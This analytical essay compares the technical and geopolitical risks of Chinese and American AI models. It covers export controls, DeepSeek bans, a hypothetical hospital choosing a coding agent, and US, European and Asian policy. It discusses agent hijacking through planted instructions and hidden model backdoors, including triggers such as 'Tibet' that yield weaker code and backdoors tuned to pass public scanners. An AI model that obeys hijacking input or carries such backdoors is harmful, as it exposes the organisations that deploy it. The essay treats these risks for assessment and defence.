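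The shutdown weakened the cyber defences of American allies that had relied on the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost access. Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get the models back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Politicians as far apart as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders called for Europe to control more of its own AI, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European governments to treat such dependence as a priority.

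An analysis published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP argues that Washington had not built a "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, and officials probably used export controls because no other legal tool was available. This is a fair reading of the motive, but a French hospital that had relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it that evening.

US authorities can also obtain foreigners' data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can use a valid warrant to make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The legal protections are stronger than in China, because a judge generally has to approve the warrant and the company can challenge it in court. Anthropic publicly criticised the June order on the day it arrived, and a member of Congress questioned it within a week. A Chinese company that received a secret intelligence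 request could do nothing similar. These protections make abuse less likely, but they gave Anthropic's foreign customers no say in the June order.

For a company outside the United States and China, a downloaded model from either country is safer against a sudden shutdown than a hosted model from either. Neither government could switch off a copy of gpt-oss or Qwen running on a server in Nairobi.

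## Whether the two kinds of risk should be assessed separately

Buyers and governments can assess most technical and geopolitical risks separately, and they will usually decide better if they do, because a remedy for one often does nothing about the other. For example, most restrictions that governments have adopted target DeepSeek and its handling of data, and do little about hijacked agents, insecure code or criminals who download the weights. The main exception is a hidden backdoor, because how far a clean test result can be trusted depends on who might have planted one.

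### The case for separation

Security teams can measure how often planted instructions hijack a model and repeat each other's tests, but nobody can measure what Beijing might ask of Moonshot. The evidence about that comes from laws, ownership records, military purchasing notices and secret intelligence, much of which a buyer such as a hospital can't check for itself. If a buyer assesses the two risks together, strong evidence of one can make weak evidence of the other seem more convincing. CAISI's hijacking results are good evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models were insecure, but they don't make it more likely that DeepSeek works for Chinese intelligence.

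Evidence about the two kinds of risk goes out of date at different rates. A jailbreak result applies to one version of a model, and Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months. China's National Intelligence Law has applied to every version since 2017. But geopolitical risk can also change faster than a model does. Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner alters them, while a government can change its policy suddenly, as the US government did when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

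The remedies differ too. Limiting which files and websites an agent can reach makes hijacking less dangerous, but it wouldn't help a company if Beijing stopped new releases. The company would then need a second model it had already tested. Switching from Kimi K2.6 to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra would end its dependence on a Chinese developer, but Nemotron was easier to hijack in Superagent's small test.

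### Two questions for sorting worries

To help classify a concern, an assessor can ask whether it would remain if the model passed every technical test, and whether it would remain if a developer in another country had published identical weights.

Agent hijacking is a clear case of technical risk. A model that passed every hijacking test would raise no concern about hijacking, and one that failed would be just as dangerous if it came from Canada. The risk of depending on future releases is different because it depends on the developer, whatever the model's test results. Alibaba could stop publishing Qwen models even if the current one scored perfectly, and Beijing has authority over Alibaba that it wouldn't have over a Canadian developer.

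Political censorship counts as a technical risk, even though Chinese law is a likely cause, because a buyer can test for it and the same weights would give the same answers whoever published them.

Some fears would remain even if a model passed more tests or came from another country. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, American officials and lawmakers worry that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. Passing more tests would only make a model more useful to an army, and a foreign origin wouldn't stop the Chinese army from using it, since Chinese military researchers have already built on Meta's Llama. The fear is about China's military power, and an American shop adds little or nothing to that power by answering customers' emails with a downloaded copy of Qwen.

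The buyer of a hosted service has to assess the technical and geopolitical risks of both the model and the company that runs it. DeepSeek's exposed database was a technical risk, while the Chinese authorities' power to demand data is a geopolitical one.

Neither question gives a clear answer for backdoors. A model that passed "every technical test" would be safe if the phrase means every test that could ever exist, but some doubt remains if it means the scanners available in 2026. The same weights contain the same backdoor whoever publishes them, but a buyer can reasonably consider the developer's country when judging how likely a backdoor is.

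### The case against separation

A flaw is more dangerous when someone who knows about it also wants to use it. If a developer discovers a way to hijack its own model and tells nobody, the danger to a customer depends on whom the developer might tell later. An American hospital could reasonably worry more if the developer were Moonshot than if it were Amazon, and an Iranian hospital could reasonably worry more about Amazon.

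Governments often cite the two kinds of risk together. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on February 11, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order mentioned the Chinese government's possible access to user data as well as security flaws such as unencrypted transmission. These two problems make each other worse, because unencrypted data on its way to China is exposed to eavesdroppers along the route and to the authorities at the end. But encryption would shut out only the eavesdroppers, so an official who treated the two as one problem might think encryption solved both.

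The most practical objection to separate assessment is that a buyer makes one decision. A hospital that adopts a model takes on the risks from both its technical properties and its developer's government. The two House chairmen's inquiry was similarly broad, covering "national security, cybersecurity, and economic security implications", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

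### How separate assessments can feed one decision

A buyer can commission two assessments and then combine them, but adding the scores would be a mistake because the overall risk is found by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any model has a 50% chance of containing a hijacking weakness known only to its developer. Suppose also that, if the weakness exists, a Chinese developer has a 4% chance of passing it to an agency that would use it against this buyer, and an American developer has a 1% chance. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% for the Chinese model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5% for the American one, a difference of 1.5 percentage points.

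Now suppose the buyer limits its agent's permissions so strictly that only one such attack in ten could do harm. The risks fall to 0.2% and 0.05%, and the difference shrinks to 0.15 percentage points. A scorecard that added a security score to a political score would not reflect this, because the political gap would stay the same. Since the chances multiply, a buyer that protects itself well has less reason to care where the model came from.

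This works only if the buyer can estimate each number without knowing the other, which isn't possible with backdoors. As the earlier invented example showed, a clean test is much weaker evidence of safety if the opponent is a government that can try out its backdoors on public scanners first. A technical team therefore can't judge how strong its own evidence is without considering who the opponent might be.

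Deciding what to test requires political knowledge. CrowdStrike found the weaker code for Tibetan customers because its researchers knew which groups Beijing dislikes and put their names into prompts. A team told to ignore the developer's nationality would have had little reason to try "Tibet". It would be better for political analysts to suggest triggers and likely opponents before the tests, and for the testers to report what they measured without adjusting it for the country. Someone also has to be responsible for backdoors, because otherwise the security team may leave them to the analysts while the analysts assume that the scanners will catch them.

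### A hospital choosing a coding model

A hypothetical private hospital in Ohio wants an AI agent to help its programmers maintain the software that schedules operations. It is choosing between Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, which have similar general abilities. It could host either model itself or use the model developer's service.

| Risk to the hospital | Changes with the developer's country? | Changes with deployment? |
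|---|---|---|
| A foreign government obtains code or patient data | Yes | Yes, because self-hosting keeps data from the developer |
| The developer alters or withdraws a model already in use | Yes, because different governments could order it | Yes, because this can happen only with a hosted service |
| The developer stops publishing new versions | Yes | Little |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Yes, in the hospital's estimate | Partly, because a hosted service could also add one later |
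| Washington bans Chinese models | Yes | Little |
| An attacker hijacks the agent | No consistent difference | Yes, because filters and permissions vary |
| Serving software has a security flaw | No | Yes, because a self-hosting hospital must install the updates |
| The model writes insecure code for ordinary tasks | No consistent difference among open-weight models | No |
| Criminals attack the hospital with another open-weight model | No | No |

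Deployment makes the biggest difference to the hospital's data. The hospital's code may contain passwords, and its test files may contain real patient records. If the hospital self-hosts and controls the agent's outgoing connections, neither developer receives this material, so Kimi and Ergo no longer differ on this risk.

Self-hosting would also make the hospital responsible for updates and filters. If it has only two overworked programmers, it could be less secure than if it paid Amazon to run Ergo. With either model, the hospital could sensibly start with an agent that can propose changes to the scheduling software but can't install them or open patient records.

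The hospital should have both models do the same tasks on its own software, with the hospital's real name left in the files, and count the flaws. A good result would give no evidence about a trigger that doesn't appear in those files.

If the hospital self-hosts, the model's origin still affects the chance of a backdoor, access to future versions, and the risk of US government restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen want to keep Chinese-developed models out of "high-risk critical infrastructure functions". The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so a hospital that built on Kimi might have to replace it even if the model had never caused a problem. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months.

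For this hospital, origin should probably be a tiebreaker. If Ergo did as well as Kimi in the tests, Ergo would be the better choice, because it avoids the risk of an American ban and some of the doubt about backdoors. If Kimi wrote clearly safer code, a well-run copy of Kimi could be the safer option. A military hospital that treats intelligence officers could reasonably rule Kimi out before testing, since a hostile state would have much more reason to attack that hospital.

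### Bans on government devices

Early American restrictions on DeepSeek mostly concerned its use on government equipment. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department banned DeepSeek from government devices, the Navy told its members not to use the model, and New York State banned it over privacy and censorship. One state's order, described in *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), bars state employees from using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

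These bans are a reasonable response to the risk that officials will type confidential information into a service that Chinese authorities can access. They protect much less well against insecure code. Under the order that Inside Global Tech describes, a contractor could apparently still write software with DeepSeek on its own computers and sell it to the state. The bans also don't cover any other hijackable models on government devices, including American ones.

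A Senate bill on DeepSeek, S.765, also focuses on the service. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. This wording may not cover weights that an agency downloads and runs itself. In early 2025, lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas took a broader approach, with bills to keep other Chinese AI models off state devices as well.

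### The federal order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went much further in an order dated July 24, 2026, which it published on October 20. The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It exempts national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use in some of those.

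The order doesn't apply to private companies or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The Ohio hospital could still use DeepSeek, but a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, would need an exception.

Most of the risks DHS lists concern data. They include DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese government's legal powers, the personal information the service collects, and flaws in the iPhone app. DHS adds that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". If an American contractor runs R1 on an American server and sends nothing to DeepSeek, only this last risk applies, so the ban on self-hosted products rests on the reason DHS develops least.

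The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it is also too narrow to address a general concern about Chinese state power. An agency could replace DeepSeek with GLM and still comply, even though Z.ai's parent company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List and the House chairmen suspect it of contact with the Chinese military. If the concern were instead hijacking, DHS would need to set a standard that Nemotron also had to meet.

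Agencies may struggle to find everything the order covers. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes other companies' products as a major tracking problem. An official who buys a coding assistant may not know that its maker started from DeepSeek's weights, just as Cursor's customers didn't know about Kimi.

Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if they have a compelling reason, such as a mission-critical need, and describe any other protections they would use. The notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days, but if they ran from the date on the order, they ended on September 22, four weeks before publication.

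The law behind the order makes it hard to tell how much each kind of risk counted. Congress passed it in 2018, a year after DHS barred agencies from using Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The law created a council that reviews public and secret information about a supplier or product and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

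This process reaches one decision from both kinds of evidence, so an agency can't tell whether the data risk alone would have justified the order. If DHS stated its findings on each risk separately, an agency that wanted to run DeepSeek offline could show that it had dealt with the data risk, and DHS could then say whether the chance of a backdoor was still too high.

### Bills and recommendations in Congress

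The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend the federal restrictions from one company to a class of developers. The same federal council would list AI systems from developers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and federal agencies could not buy or use those systems without an exemption. Moolenaar was still recommending a federal ban on Chinese models in November 2026, which suggests the bill had not become law. The House has been slow with AI legislation in general. By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

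The act is almost purely a geopolitical measure. Whatever its test results, a Chinese model would stay on the list unless its developer could show that it was free of foreign control. A Western model would stay off the list even if it failed every test. This approach makes sense for the risks of dependence and state pressure, but for insecure code, it could lead an agency to replace a Chinese model with an American one that writes less secure code.

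The chairmen's twelve recommendations cover both kinds of risk. An American open-weight programme would mainly reduce dependence, since it would give companies an alternative to Chinese models. In the ranking the chairmen used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, though that was before Amazon released Ergo. The programme wouldn't make agents harder to hijack unless it also set security requirements for the models it paid for.

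A standard for recording models' origins and an AI bill of materials would help with both kinds of risk. They would tell a buyer which test results and which government's powers are relevant, though they wouldn't make any model safer. Of all the recommendations, these have the strongest case, even for someone who thinks the fears about China are exaggerated.

Smalley reports that the chairmen also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models. This would address technical risk, but testing only Chinese models would be a mistake. Without American models in the same tests, evaluators couldn't tell a weakness specific to Chinese models from one that all open-weight models share, and buyers would learn nothing about the alternatives.

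The proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure would reduce the government's exposure to backdoors and dependence. But unless its narrow waiver applied, the ban would also exclude Kimi K2.5, which wrote code that was no less secure for a US government customer in Booz Allen's test. It also would not stop criminals from using GLM-5.3 to attack a power company.

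Another bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Warnings could help a small company that has never thought about a model's origin, but could mislead it if they left out that Western open-weight models have many of the same weaknesses.

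These are all proposals, and private American companies remain largely free to use Chinese models. According to a July 2026 CNBC report relayed by Slashdot, some government departments had banned the models, but nothing prohibited US companies from adopting them.

### Restrictions on open weights in general

Bans on Chinese suppliers don't stop criminals from misusing open-weight models, because criminals don't follow procurement rules. A restriction on all powerful open-weight models would address this risk, and it would matter most for models with strong hacking capabilities, whatever their origin. The United States has no general ban of this kind, as Amazon's release of Ergo on December 1 shows.

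Hall reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, like Lambert, doubts that a purely American restriction would stop malicious people elsewhere. Such a restriction would also remove the Western models that companies could use instead of Chinese ones. So a measure against technical risk could increase geopolitical risk, which is a good reason to assess its effect on each.

Defenders would also lose a useful tool. Uren reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, GLM-5.2 helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

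In July 2026, after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese developers would be "on the table". These measures might protect American companies' investments, but they wouldn't make existing copies of Moonshot's Kimi models safer. If they left Moonshot with too few chips to publish new models, its foreign users would lose updates because of the American government's actions rather than the Chinese government's.

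### Measures in Europe and Asia

European governments have mostly treated DeepSeek as a data protection problem. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from public administration in July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency. The warning exempted open models that an organisation runs locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. This exemption fits the evidence on data better than the American order does, but it leaves each Czech agency to consider whether the weights might contain a backdoor.

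The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whatever their nationality, unlike a ban on particular suppliers. The duties are lighter for open models unless they pose what the act calls "systemic risk". The act can therefore address weak safeguards in both Llama and Qwen, but it wasn't designed to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States or China.

At the end of January 2025, Taiwan told its government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and in February South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers. The Korea Times reported that South Korea acted because of data collection and possible leaks. The block may have kept official documents off DeepSeek's servers, but it could not protect the South Korean banks that an attacker broke into with the help of a DeepSeek model a year and a half later.

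In January 2025, India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools on office devices, including both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because of the risk to confidential documents. The rule applies regardless of a tool's country of origin. This is a consistent way to treat hosted services for a government that trusts neither the United States nor China with its budget plans, though it gives up the benefits of both countries' tools.
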